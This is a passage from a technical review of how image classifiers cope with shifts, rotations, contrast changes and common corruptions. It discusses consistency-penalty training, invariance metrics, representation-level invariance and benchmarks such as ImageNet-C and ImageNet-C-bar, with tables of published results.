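*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* changes the end of the older VGG-16 network so that it averages each filter's responses over the whole image. On 160 ImageNet classes and shifts of up to 50 pixels, the average loss of accuracy relative to centred images fell from 9 points to 5 in one version and 6 in another. Overall accuracy was about the same or slightly higher. The study did not count changed predictions, some of which may have cancelled out in the accuracy figures. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, accuracy varied periodically with the size of the shift and recovered whenever the shift was a multiple of the subsampling factor.

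Singh and colleagues achieve exact invariance with a different method. Each subsampling layer finds the strongest response in its input and computes its output relative to that position, so the reference point moves with the object. On CIFAR-10, this reduced ResNet-18's flip rate under shifts from 9.1% to zero and raised its accuracy from 92.0% to 95.5%. The new layer takes about ten times as long to run as ordinary subsampling. Invariance is guaranteed only for whole-pixel shifts that wrap around, where pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other.

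Shifts by a fraction of a pixel are harder. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, compared three versions of a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image in patches, on ImageNet. One version adapts its sampling positions to the image. Another, their own, filters out the fine detail that subsampling would distort. The last column is worst-case accuracy over whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels in each direction:

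| Version | Original accuracy | Flip rate, whole-pixel shift | Flip rate, half-pixel shift | Worst-case accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 82.0% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 70.9% |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 0% | 6.0% | 81.3% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 81.3% |

The adaptive version never changes its prediction under whole-pixel shifts, so its worst-case accuracy equals its original accuracy. It is much less stable under half-pixel shifts, where the alias-free version does best. That version took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the standard one.

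These results are also for wrap-around shifts. When a real camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the picture and something new enters on the other side. Shifman and Weiss tested a convolutional network with guaranteed invariance to wrap-around shifts on realistic one-pixel shifts. A random shift changed the predicted label on about 1% of images, and the worst shift changed it on 2.7%. They then used the network's internal features to find each image's closest match among 1,300 pictures of the same class. For about one image in ten, some one-pixel shift changed the match. A network can therefore have a low flip rate on labels and still be unstable for other uses of its features.

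Shifman and Weiss also propose a fix that needs no retraining. A fixed rule scores every possible crop of the image and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. After a small shift, the same crop usually scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. For DINOv2, this reduced the flip rate under random one-pixel shifts from 2.4% to 0.5% but lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%.

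## Training on two transformations and testing on the whole family

In the one-pixel tests of Azulay and Weiss, augmentation helped little with transformations outside the range used in training. In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested whether developers could save effort by training a classifier only on the two ends of a range, such as rotations by 0 and 60 degrees, and relying on it to handle the angles between them. Their networks are now old, but the study is still useful because it measured each network's original accuracy, worst-case accuracy and a separate invariance score, which often give different results.

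### The families and the training methods

The main experiments used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with three transformation families:

| Family | Members tested | Members used in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texture | The original, and four copies that lose more and more fine detail | The original and the copy with the least detail |
| Rotation | 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees | 0 and 60 degrees |
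| Contrast | x, x/2, x/4, 1 − x, (1 − x)/2 and (1 − x)/4 | x and 1 − x |

In the contrast family, x is a pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The transformation 1 − x produces a photographic negative, and dividing by 2 or 4 produces a darker image with less contrast. Worst-case accuracy covers the whole family, so here it includes both training and held-out transformations. Three of the five rotations and four of the six contrast changes were held out.

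Wang and colleagues compared a network trained without augmentation, plain augmentation, and augmentation with each of six consistency penalties. The first penalty sums the absolute differences between the scores for an image and its transformed copy, and the second sums the squared differences. The third uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two score vectors and ignores their lengths. The fourth uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The last two compare whole batches of images. The Wasserstein penalty measures how far the outputs for the originals would have to move to match the outputs for the copies. The discriminator penalty trains a small second network to tell the two batches apart and rewards the classifier for making this difficult.

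There is a theoretical argument for training on two extremes. Under six assumptions, Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

worst-case error ≤ average training error at the two extremes + Σᵢ ‖f(a⁺(xᵢ)) − f(a⁻(xᵢ))‖₁ + φ

where a⁺ and a⁻ are the extreme transformations, f here gives the classifier's output probabilities, ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute differences, and φ is a term that shrinks as the training set grows. If the classifier is right at both ends and its outputs there are close together, it has little room to go wrong in between. The crucial assumption is that no two members of the family produce outputs further apart than the two extremes do. This depends on the trained classifier as well as on the images, so it can fail. The middle term is also a sum over all training images and can easily exceed 1, so the bound is a reason to try the penalty rather than a usable guarantee.

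### A score based on nearest neighbours

The invariance score measures whether a classifier's outputs for the copies of one image are closer to each other than to its outputs for other images. For a family of t transformations, the procedure is:

1. Take all test images of one class, apply every transformation to each, and pool the copies.
2. For each copy, find the t copies in the pool whose outputs are nearest to its own. The copy itself counts as one of them, at distance zero.
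3. Count how many of these t neighbours come from the same original image, and divide by t.
4. Average over all copies in the class, and then over classes.

The score is 100% if every image's copies are each other's nearest neighbours. Each copy always counts as one of its own neighbours, so the lowest possible score is about 1/t, which is 20% for texture and rotation and 17% for contrast.

Suppose a network sees three handwritten sevens at three angles and gives the label "7" these probabilities, with the rest always going to "1":

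| | 0° | 30° | 60° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven A | 99.2% | 90.2% | 70.2% |
| Seven B | 99.0% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Seven C | 98.8% | 89.8% | 69.8% |

The network labels all nine copies correctly, so its worst-case accuracy is 100%. But the three nearest neighbours of the upright copy of seven A are itself and the other two upright sevens, so only one of the three comes from seven A. The same is true of every other copy, so the invariance score is 33%, the lowest possible. If the rows and columns of the table were swapped, each seven would get nearly the same probability at every angle, and the score would be 100% with no change in worst-case accuracy. If the network also mistook every seven for a "1", the score would still be 100%, but accuracy would be zero.

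The score depends only on which copies are nearest, not on how far away they are. Shrinking every gap in the table a hundredfold would leave the score at 33%, although the outputs would be almost identical. A low score on MNIST may reflect differences too small to matter, because a good network gives nearly every seven a probability close to 100% of being a seven. The score also depends on the test set, since a class with many similar images offers more chances for the wrong neighbour to be closest.

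### Correct labels with scattered outputs

On MNIST, original accuracy was between 98.5% and 99.4% for every method on rotation and contrast, so it hardly distinguishes them. The other two measures do:

| Training | Rotation, worst-case accuracy | Rotation, invariance score | Contrast, worst-case accuracy | Contrast, invariance score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated | 28.9% | 20.6% | 26.0% | 20.7% |
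| Plain augmentation | 93.6% | 58.3% | 95.4% | 37.5% |
| Absolute differences | 95.2% | 66.0% | 96.8% | 41.4% |
| Squared differences | 95.1% | 65.4% | 97.4% | 41.3% |
| Cosine similarity | 93.5% | 29.1% | 97.9% | 26.3% |
| KL divergence | 94.5% | 71.9% | 88.4% | 40.3% |
| Wasserstein | 92.3% | 48.7% | 87.2% | 28.4% |
| Discriminator | 93.2% | 39.3% | 97.7% | 20.0% |

On contrast, the discriminator method raised worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 97.7%, but its invariance score was no better than the untreated network's. The KL method's worst-case accuracy was nine points lower than the discriminator method's, and its invariance score was twice as high. On texture, the discriminator method lowered the invariance score from 92.4% to 35.0% while raising worst-case accuracy from 98.3% to 98.8%.

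The labels can be correct even when the outputs are scattered, because the correct class only needs the highest score, as with the three sevens. Some methods probably scatter the outputs more than others because of the form of their penalty. A discriminator compares the copies as a group with the originals as a group, so it would not detect a swap between the outputs for the negatives of seven A and seven B. Cosine similarity compares matching pairs, but it ignores the length of the score vector, which affects the network's confidence.

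Results on CIFAR-10 also conflict. For rotation, penalizing absolute differences gave the second-highest worst-case accuracy (50.7%) but the lowest invariance score (40.7%, against 47.3% for the untreated network). Penalizing squared differences gave the highest worst-case accuracy (51.1%) but the lowest original accuracy (78.1%, against 88.5% untreated). No method was best on every measure, so Wang and colleagues' preference for squared differences is a compromise.

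An earlier version of the study, *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), contains an even clearer comparison. On CIFAR-10 texture, the KL and discriminator methods had almost the same worst-case accuracy (58.7% and 57.9%), but their original accuracy was 58.7% and 76.6%, and their invariance scores were 100% and 32.2%. The KL network became insensitive to loss of detail partly by doing worse on detailed images.

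In the earlier version, Wang and colleagues also ran a direct check on 1,000 training digits. They tested whether each digit's own copy, rotated by 60 degrees, was closer to it in the network's outputs than any other digit's rotated copy. This was true for 0.5% of digits in an untreated network, 15.2% after plain augmentation, and 99.9% after training with a penalty on the most damaging rotation of each digit. Plain augmentation gives a digit and its rotated copy the same class label, but it doesn't train the network to match that copy to the original rather than to another digit of the same class.

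### Why a penalty can collapse the outputs

A consistency penalty is zero if the network gives every input the same scores. Only the ordinary loss on the labels discourages this, so a large enough penalty weight pushes the network towards a constant classifier.

Wang and colleagues recorded one such collapse in 2020. A network trained with the KL penalty on MNIST texture scored 9.8% on every accuracy measure. Zeros make up 9.8% of the MNIST test set, so the network probably predicted "0" every time. A network with constant outputs would appear perfectly invariant if invariance were measured by the distance between the outputs for an image and its copy. The collapsed network's nearest-neighbour score was only 28.0%, because when all outputs coincide, an image's own copies are no closer to it than those of other images.

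The averages published in 2022 seem to hide a similar failure. For the KL method on MNIST texture, Wang and colleagues report an original accuracy of 68.7% with a standard deviation of 41 points over three runs. Two runs at about 98% and one at 9.8% would produce these figures, and none of those runs is close to the average.

### Tuning by worst-case accuracy

Wang and colleagues tried eight weights between 10⁻⁷ and 1 for each penalty. They reported all three measures at the weight with the highest worst-case accuracy, because choosing the weight that gave the closest outputs might have selected a collapsed network. This choice is reasonable, but it affects the comparison.

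The discriminator's invariance score of 20.0% on contrast was measured at the weight that gave the best worst-case accuracy. Another weight might have given much better invariance with slightly lower worst-case accuracy. The table therefore shows that high worst-case accuracy does not guarantee a high invariance score, but it does not show the best invariance score each method can reach.

Choosing the penalty weight by worst-case accuracy also tends to raise the worst-case accuracy reported for the chosen setting. If eight settings are equally good and their results vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best result will on average be about 1.4 points above the typical one. Plain augmentation has no penalty weight to tune, so its results don't get this increase. On CIFAR-10 rotation, squared differences beat plain augmentation by 2.1 points and the runs varied by about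 one point, so selection could explain much of the lead. The runs on MNIST rotation varied by only 0.1 points, too little for selection to explain the 1.5-point lead there.

Tuning also weakens the claim that part of the family was unseen. The network never trained on a rotation of 30 degrees, but its penalty weight was chosen partly based on accuracy at 30 degrees. A strict held-out test would exclude the test angles from both training and tuning.

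The two versions of the study show that classifiers with similar worst-case accuracy can differ widely on the other measures. For squared differences on CIFAR-10 rotation, worst-case accuracy was 51.7% in 2020 and 51.1% in 2022, but the invariance score fell from 85.2% to 55.2% and original accuracy rose from 68.2% to 78.1%. The two versions used different network settings and ranges of weights.

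### Between and beyond the training angles

In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, ResNet-34, Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at each angle. Some networks trained only on 0 and 60 degrees, while others trained on whichever of the five angles from 0 to 60 degrees gave the highest loss for each image. The penalty is the one on squared differences. A rotation of 345 degrees is equivalent to 15 degrees in the opposite direction from the training angles.

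| Test angle | Untreated | Two angles | Two angles, penalty | Worst of five | Worst of five, penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300° | 22.0% | 22.3% | 32.0% | 33.8% | 40.1% |
| 315° | 25.7% | 28.3% | 39.0% | 34.8% | 42.5% |
| 330° | 38.7% | 43.2% | 54.9% | 38.4% | 48.5% |
| 345° | 65.0% | 63.6% | 71.7% | 45.7% | 67.7% |
| 0° | 83.6% | 81.2% | 84.9% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| 15° | 69.4% | 69.3% | 79.0% | 86.6% | 88.7% |
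| 30° | 45.6% | 59.7% | 74.6% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
| 45° | 32.8% | 71.5% | 80.1% | 87.4% | 88.7% |
| 60° | 25.8% | 79.2% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 88.2% |
| Average | 45.4% | 57.6% | 66.5% | 63.9% | 71.1% |

The benefit of training at only 0 and 60 degrees carries over only partly to the angles in between. With plain augmentation, accuracy at 30 degrees is about 20 points lower than at either end. Adding the penalty halves this gap with the same two training angles, and training on all five angles removes it.

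The last network is much less accurate outside the training range, averaging 88.3% on its five training angles and 49.7% on the four others. Worst-of-five training without the penalty reduced accuracy at 345 degrees to 45.7%, compared with 65.0% for the untreated network, apparently because it biased the network toward clockwise rotation.

On MNIST, networks can also have high worst-case accuracy but low held-out accuracy. The 2020 version tested the contrast methods on four related changes in which the darkest parts of the image become grey or nearly white. The network trained on the worst of all six contrast changes with the penalty had a worst-case accuracy of 98.9% and an invariance score of 87.9%, but a held-out accuracy of 48.4%. The network trained on two changes with the same penalty had a lower invariance score (41.7%) but a higher held-out accuracy (65.1%).

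### Averages over 24 angles

In 2022, Wang and colleagues extended the ResNet test to every multiple of 15 degrees, 24 angles in all. They report two averages. "Main" covers the nine angles from 300 degrees through 0 to 60 degrees, where the rotated photograph very likely keeps its label. "All" covers the full circle. Since both weight the angles equally, they also determine the average over the remaining 15:

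other 15 angles = (24 × all − 9 × main) / 15

| Network and training | Main | All | Other 15 angles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet, untreated | 45.4% | 31.2% | 22.7% |
| ResNet, two angles, penalty | 66.5% | 48.1% | 37.1% |
| ResNet, worst of five, penalty | 71.1% | 52.8% | 41.8% |
| Equivariant Transformer, untreated | 56.9% | 39.5% | 29.1% |
| Equivariant Transformer, two angles, penalty | 65.1% | 52.6% | 45.1% |
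| Equivariant Transformer, worst of five, penalty | 57.7% | 46.1% | 39.1% |

The Equivariant Transformer is a network designed to handle rotation. Its two-angle version has almost the same "all" score as the best ResNet, 52.6% against 52.8%, but the ResNet is six points better on the main angles and about three points worse on the others. The best training method also depends on the network, since worst-of-five training helped the ResNet most and the Equivariant Transformer least.

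How to interpret "all" depends on whether large rotations preserve the label. They can turn a 6 into a 9, but they don't change the class of the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. Training on angles up to 60 degrees raised the ResNet's accuracy on the 15 large rotations from 22.7% to 41.8%, which supports this. Most of those photographs must still contain usable evidence of their class, but some may be too ambiguous for anyone to label, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

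Even if every rotation preserves the label, "all" gives 62.5% of its weight to rotations of 75 degrees or more. This may suit a drone camera that looks straight down, but "main" is a better fit for a hand-held camera. Neither average measures worst-case accuracy. The best ResNet averages 71.1% on "main" but gets only 40.1% at 300 degrees, so its worst-case accuracy over the nine main angles is at most 40.1%.

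### Invariance inside the network

The nearest-neighbour score uses a classifier's final outputs, but many researchers are more interested in the classifier's internal representation, the list of numbers the network computes just before the output step. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, proves that predictions alone can't in general determine whether this representation is invariant.

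The proof splits a classifier into a representation h and a final step c, so that the output is c(h(x)). Now add extra numbers q(x) to the representation, such as a code for the image's orientation, and let the final step ignore them:

new representation = (h(x), q(x))

new output = c(h(x))

The output is the same as before for every input. But even if h was invariant to rotation, the new representation is not, because q changes when the image is rotated. Two classifiers can therefore make the same predictions on every input when only one of them has an invariant representation.

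Sevetlidis applied this construction to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.1% accuracy. The added numbers came from a network trained to encode which of several transformations an image had undergone. Predictions and scores stayed exactly the same. A simple classifier that tried to identify the transformation from the representation improved from 59.5% to 79.1%. Adding the same quantity of random numbers made no difference. The average relative change in the representation,

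‖h(g(x)) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

where g is the transformation, rose for horizontal flips, colour changes, crops and rotations alike. The results on STL-10, another set of photographs, were similar.

These experiments are deliberately artificial, since nobody builds a classifier with an unused orientation code. But ordinary training can also leave unused information in the representation, and testing on labels wouldn't reveal it, for the reason given in the proof. The proof doesn't apply if the final step is one-to-one, because the output then changes whenever the representation does, and the two kinds of invariance coincide. A final step that outputs only a label can't be one-to-one in a useful network, because many different images share a label.

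The construction can also lower the measured change. Suppose a representation has length 3 and moves by 1.2 when the image is rotated, a relative change of 0.4. Appending a constant 4 to the representation raises its length to 5 and cuts the relative change to 0.24, although the network is no more stable. A milder version of this effect appears in the CIFAR-10 results, where adding a summary of the image's colours, which rotation hardly affects, lowered the measured change under rotation by 0.037. The nearest-neighbour score of Wang and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses only outputs, which unused numbers don't affect.

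A representation can change under rotation in an orderly way. In the example of the three sevens, each rotation lowered the probability by about the same amount for every digit. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) distinguishes two properties of a network's layers. A layer is equivariant if one fixed linear rule converts its response to any original image into its response to the transformed copy, and invariant if the response stays roughly the same. In the deepest layers of a ResNet-18, augmentation with small rotations, shifts and changes of size raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62 and the invariance score from 0.28 to 0.41, where 1 is the maximum. The network became more stable while keeping more information about how the image had been transformed.

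### The largest angle between embeddings

Internal invariance matters most when other people build on a representation. A vision foundation model turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, which developers use for classification, search or depth estimation. The model's creators can't test every later use, so they need to measure invariance directly on the embeddings.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, propose one based on the largest angle between the embeddings of any two edited versions of an image, the original included:

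(1 − cos of the largest angle) / 2

The measure is 0 if all the embeddings are identical, 0.25 if the largest angle between them is 60 degrees and 0.5 if it is 90. Like worst-case accuracy, it can't improve when the family grows. It also depends only on the two most distant versions. Three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle score only 0.75, although they are about as spread out as three embeddings can be. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings, which is 1 in this case.

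Liu and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Meta on nine common edits, each at five strengths. The models' ranking depended on the edit. Under JPEG compression, the average radius was 0.038 for one of Meta's DINOv2 models and 0.084 for an OpenAI CLIP model of the same size and design. Under defocus blur, the order reversed, with 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. Accuracy on edited images fell roughly linearly as either measure rose, so after fitting a line on labelled images, they could predict that accuracy for new images from the embeddings alone.

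Neither measure detects collapse, and training for a low score encourages it. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP only to make the embeddings of an image and its compressed copies more similar, the model became more robust but less useful. When they added a second objective that kept the embeddings of unedited images close to their old values, fine-tuning left accuracy almost unchanged.

Angles are also hard to compare between models. If a model places different photographs 80 degrees apart on average, a shift of 10 degrees is small. If it places them 15 degrees apart, the same shift may be enough to confuse one photograph with another. Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, deal with this by dividing by the distance to other images:

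1 − (distance from an image to its copy / average distance from the image to other images)

A score of 1 means the copy has the same representation as the original, and 0 means it is as far from the original as an average unrelated image. On CIFAR-10, the later layers of a network trained with heavy augmentation were no more invariant than the raw pixels. Adding a penalty on the same ratio made most layers considerably more invariant and changed accuracy little, from 91.5% to 92.2%.

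*The Right Future for Action* (2026), a study of models that predict future states to choose actions, uses this kind of normalization. It divides the shift caused by each visual change by the average distance between different scenes. Among versions of a model that learned from different image encoders, the one based on V-JEPA2 shifted least under all seven changes tested, which included blur, new lighting and new background textures.

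## Image corruptions that were left out of training

Wang and colleagues tested networks on rotation angles that were left out of training, but the training data did include other rotations. Classifiers in use must also handle entirely new kinds of change, such as frost on a lens or bit errors from a failing sensor. Researchers estimate how well a classifier will handle such changes, which they call corruptions, by testing it on noise, blur, weather effects and compression damage that its developers left out of training. How well the result carries over to other corruptions depends on how much the test corruptions differ from the training data, which is hard to establish.

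### ImageNet-C and its average

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five severities, which makes 75 test sets. The corruptions are three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10.

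The simplest score is the average accuracy or error rate over all 75 test sets. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy with each corruption weighted by its real-world frequency. Those frequencies are unknown, so the score weights all corruptions equally. The details of a corruption, such as the pattern of fog, vary randomly between photographs, but the test does not search for the pattern that lowers accuracy most.

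Some corruptions hide more of the picture than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network:

corruption error = (sum of the classifier's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five severities)

The mean over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better. A relative version first subtracts each network's error rate on the original images, so it measures how much corruption raises the error rate. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, much better than AlexNet's, but a relative mCE of 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. It makes fewer errors on corrupted images because it is more accurate on the originals (23.9% error, against 43.5% for AlexNet).

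Accuracy on corrupted images can also improve while stability gets worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second test, ImageNet-P, from sequences of slightly changing frames, and counted how often the prediction changes within each sequence. Batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values, lowered VGG-19's mCE from 88.9% to 81.6% but made its predictions change more often on these sequences.

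Developers should not train on ImageNet-C's fifteen test corruptions. If they did, a good score would be little evidence of accuracy on other corruptions. They may train with cropping, mirroring and other distortions, and Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur, for tuning. Under this rule, accuracy on ImageNet-C is a held-out transformation accuracy, averaged over the fifteen corruptions.

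However, the rule excludes corruptions by name, so it permits uniform noise and forbids Gaussian noise, although both add a random amount to every pixel. There was some reason to think that excluding corruptions by name was enough. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite Vasiljevic and colleagues, who had found that training on one type of blur did not carry over well to other blurs.

### How shifted copies can stand in for motion blur

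Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested whether excluding the exact corruptions from training is enough. In a small first experiment, they trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each using one simple type of transformation for augmentation. They made several randomly transformed copies of each training image and laid them over one another. None of the augmentations included motion blur, but networks trained with geometric transformations, such as shifts, did much better on motion-blurred test images than a network trained on clean images, while networks trained with colour transformations did no better.

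The overlay explains the difference. Take a row of seven pixels with one bright pixel, and average it with two shifted copies:

| | Pixel values |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 0 0 0 9 0 0 0 |
| Shifted by one | 0 0 0 0 9 0 0 |
| Shifted by two | 0 0 0 0 0 9 0 |
| Average of the three | 0 0 0 3 3 3 0 |

A camera that moves steadily during the exposure smears a bright point in the same way, so the networks had in effect trained on motion blur, even though the developers had followed the rule.

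### The minimal sample distance

To study this systematically, Mintun and colleagues needed a number for how close an augmentation scheme comes to a corruption. Comparing pixels would not work well, because two different programs can produce effects that look alike. They used the features of a trained network instead:

1. Train a network with standard augmentation only. Its features for an image, h(x), are the numbers it computes just before the output.
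2. Describe each transformation t by the average change it makes to the features of 100 fixed images: v(t) = average of [h(t(x)) − h(x)].
3. Draw 100 random versions of a corruption, such as 100 different motion blurs, and average their vectors to get the corruption's mean vector, m.
4. Draw 100,000 transformations from the augmentation scheme, compute the vector of each, and take the distance from m to the nearest one.

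The result is the minimal sample distance:

minimal sample distance = minₐ ‖v(a) − m‖

where a runs over the sampled augmentations. A more familiar choice would be the distance between the two means, ‖(average of v(a)) − m‖. An invented example with two features illustrates why that works badly here. Suppose impulse noise has its mean vector at (10, 0) and motion blur at (0, 10), and the test corruption is impulse noise.

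| Augmentation scheme | Mean vector | Distance between means | Minimal sample distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half impulse noise, half motion blur | (5, 5) | 7.1 | 0 |
| 1% impulse noise, 99% motion blur | (0.1, 9.9) | 14.0 | 0 |
| Always one effect at (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The means of the first and third schemes are equally far from that of impulse noise, but only the first scheme includes impulse noise in training. Mintun and colleagues ran the mixture experiment with real networks. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, the distance between means grew steadily, but the error on impulse noise and the minimal sample distance both stayed low until the share was almost zero. They attribute the low error to networks being good at memorizing rare training examples.

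The minimal sample distance does not reflect how often a scheme produces its nearest transformation. It also depends on the number of draws, because adding draws can lower the minimum but never raise it. Distances computed from 1,000 and 100,000 draws are therefore not comparable.

### 512 augmentation schemes

Mintun and colleagues used every subset of nine simple transformations, five geometric and four of colour, as an augmentation scheme, which gives 2⁹ = 512 schemes, including the empty one. They trained a network with each scheme and compared the network's error on every CIFAR-10-C corruption with the scheme's minimal sample distance to that corruption. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which equal 1 if the schemes have the same order by distance and by error.

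| Group | Rank correlation between distance and error |
| --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaussian 0.76, shot 0.83, impulse 0.90 |
| Blur | defocus 0.83, frosted glass 0.69, motion 0.86, zoom 0.77 |
| Weather | snow 0.65, frost 0.66, fog 0.68, brightness 0.27 |
| Digital | contrast 0.66, elastic distortion 0.77, pixelation 0.35, JPEG compression 0.33 |

The correlation is above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness is the clearest exception. Mintun and colleagues suggest that their features represent it poorly, because brightness is a single simple property that already varies a lot between photographs. With features from a different network, the pattern was similar, but the correlation for brightness fell to 0.08.

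Published augmentation methods mostly fit the same trend. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square patch of each training image, is close to the noise corruptions. It is also close to frosted-glass blur, which resembles noise because it shuffles neighbouring pixels.

A correlation across schemes could have other causes, such as some transformations being better for training in general, so Mintun and colleagues ran a further experiment with the type of augmentation fixed. They drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix, which blends several chains of simple edits, and sorted them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions. Training on about 1,000 random ones worked as well as training on the full variety. About 100 of the nearest were enough to do better than the full variety, although using the nearest improved results by only about one point. Using only the most distant ones made results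 about five points worse. Training evidently needs to include some transformations similar to the corruptions, but a small proportion is enough.

### The dissimilar corruptions

If methods do well on ImageNet-C partly because their augmentations resemble its corruptions, they should do worse on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built two test sets of such corruptions, CIFAR-10-C-bar and ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C).

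They started from 30 new corruptions based on image filters and noise patterns available online, each at ten severities. From these they generated 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions. Every candidate had to be about as hard as the original benchmark for a network with standard augmentation, with an average error within one percentage point. Without this condition, the search would probably have picked the most severe distortions, and any loss of accuracy could have been due to difficulty alone. They then measured how far each candidate set lay from the original benchmark:

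distance = average over new corruptions c of [ minimum over old corruptions c′ of ‖m(c) − m(c′)‖ ]

The distance between means works here because each corruption, unlike an augmentation scheme, covers a narrow range of effects. The new set, ImageNet-C-bar, consists of the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance over several repetitions. It includes checkerboards, sparkles, concentric waves and several unusual noise patterns. Mintun and colleagues fixed the selection method before they looked at how any augmentation method performed.

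The two ImageNet sets are equally hard for a ResNet-50 with standard augmentation, so a method's error reductions on them are directly comparable. The last column divides the reduction on the new set by the reduction on the old one.

| Training | What it adds to training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Share of gain kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
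| AutoAugment | Learned combinations of common edits | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Photographs redrawn in other artistic styles | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| AugMix | Blended chains of simple edits | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | Noise in a square patch | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| ANT | Noise learned to cause errors | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment | Edits to a network's internal version of the image | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
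| DeepAugment and AugMix | Both | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian are nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar set AugMix keeps most of its gain while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its own. Patch Gaussian also beats AutoAugment by almost six points on ImageNet-C but trails it by one point on the dissimilar set. The figures for ANT and DeepAugment are less certain because those networks had already been trained with different settings.

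On CIFAR-10, standard training gives error rates of 27.0% on the old set of corruptions and 27.1% on the new one. AutoAugment has an error rate of 19.4% on the old set and 21.0% on the new one, so it keeps 80% of its improvement over standard training. AugMix goes from 11.1% to 16.0% and keeps 70% of its improvement, while Patch Gaussian goes from 17.0% to 23.8% and keeps 33%. On one of the new corruptions, a colour fringe like the ones cheap lenses produce, Patch Gaussian raises the error from 42.9% to 59.5%.

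The new corruptions could still be harder for robust networks in a way that testing the standard network would not show. Mintun and colleagues checked this with five networks whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation. Two had slightly higher error on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and three had clearly lower error. One of the three, ResNeSt-50, had an error rate of 44.4% on ImageNet-C, worse than the 41.0% of DeepAugment with AugMix. On ImageNet-C-bar, its error rate was 41.6%, almost seven points better than the 48.3% of DeepAugment with AugMix.

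The averages also depend on a few corruptions. Without checkerboards and blue noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2% on ImageNet-C-bar, compared with 57.4% for standard training, so nearly all of their remaining gain would disappear. Blue noise may not belong in the set. Mintun and colleagues point out that it is conceptually similar to impulse noise, so its large measured distance may be a failure of their features. CIFAR-10-C-bar likewise contains a circular motion blur, which most people would probably consider close to ordinary motion blur.

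Despite these problems, the older way of reporting results is still inadequate, because an error of 49% on ImageNet-C can come from a method that helps with many unfamiliar corruptions or from one that mostly helps with noise. A held-out score means little unless the evaluator also states how much the held-out transformations differ from those used in training.

Mintun and colleagues propose treating transformations like any other data in machine learning, with separate sets for training, tuning and testing. The tuning and test sets should contain dissimilar transformations, but the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning closely resemble the test corruptions. Fifteen corruptions are also a tiny sample for judging performance on all possible corruptions, even when each is applied to 50,000 photographs.

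### Average and worst-case accuracy on held-out changes

All these error rates are averages over corruptions drawn at random. Held-out worst-case accuracy is a stricter measure, for which the evaluator chooses a kind of change that training did not include and searches for the version that the classifier handles worst on each image. Average and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly even when the change is small, such as the unfamiliar border fill in Engstrom and colleagues' tests.

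*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces a worst-case evaluation. Developers may train against the usual small pixel changes, but the test uses six other families of change, including fog, snow and local warping. For each network tested, a search adjusts these changes to cause errors. Random snow has little effect on most classifiers, but lighter snowflakes chosen by the search can cause confident errors.

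Some changes are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues compare each network with one trained for the test:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies reached by training on that change)

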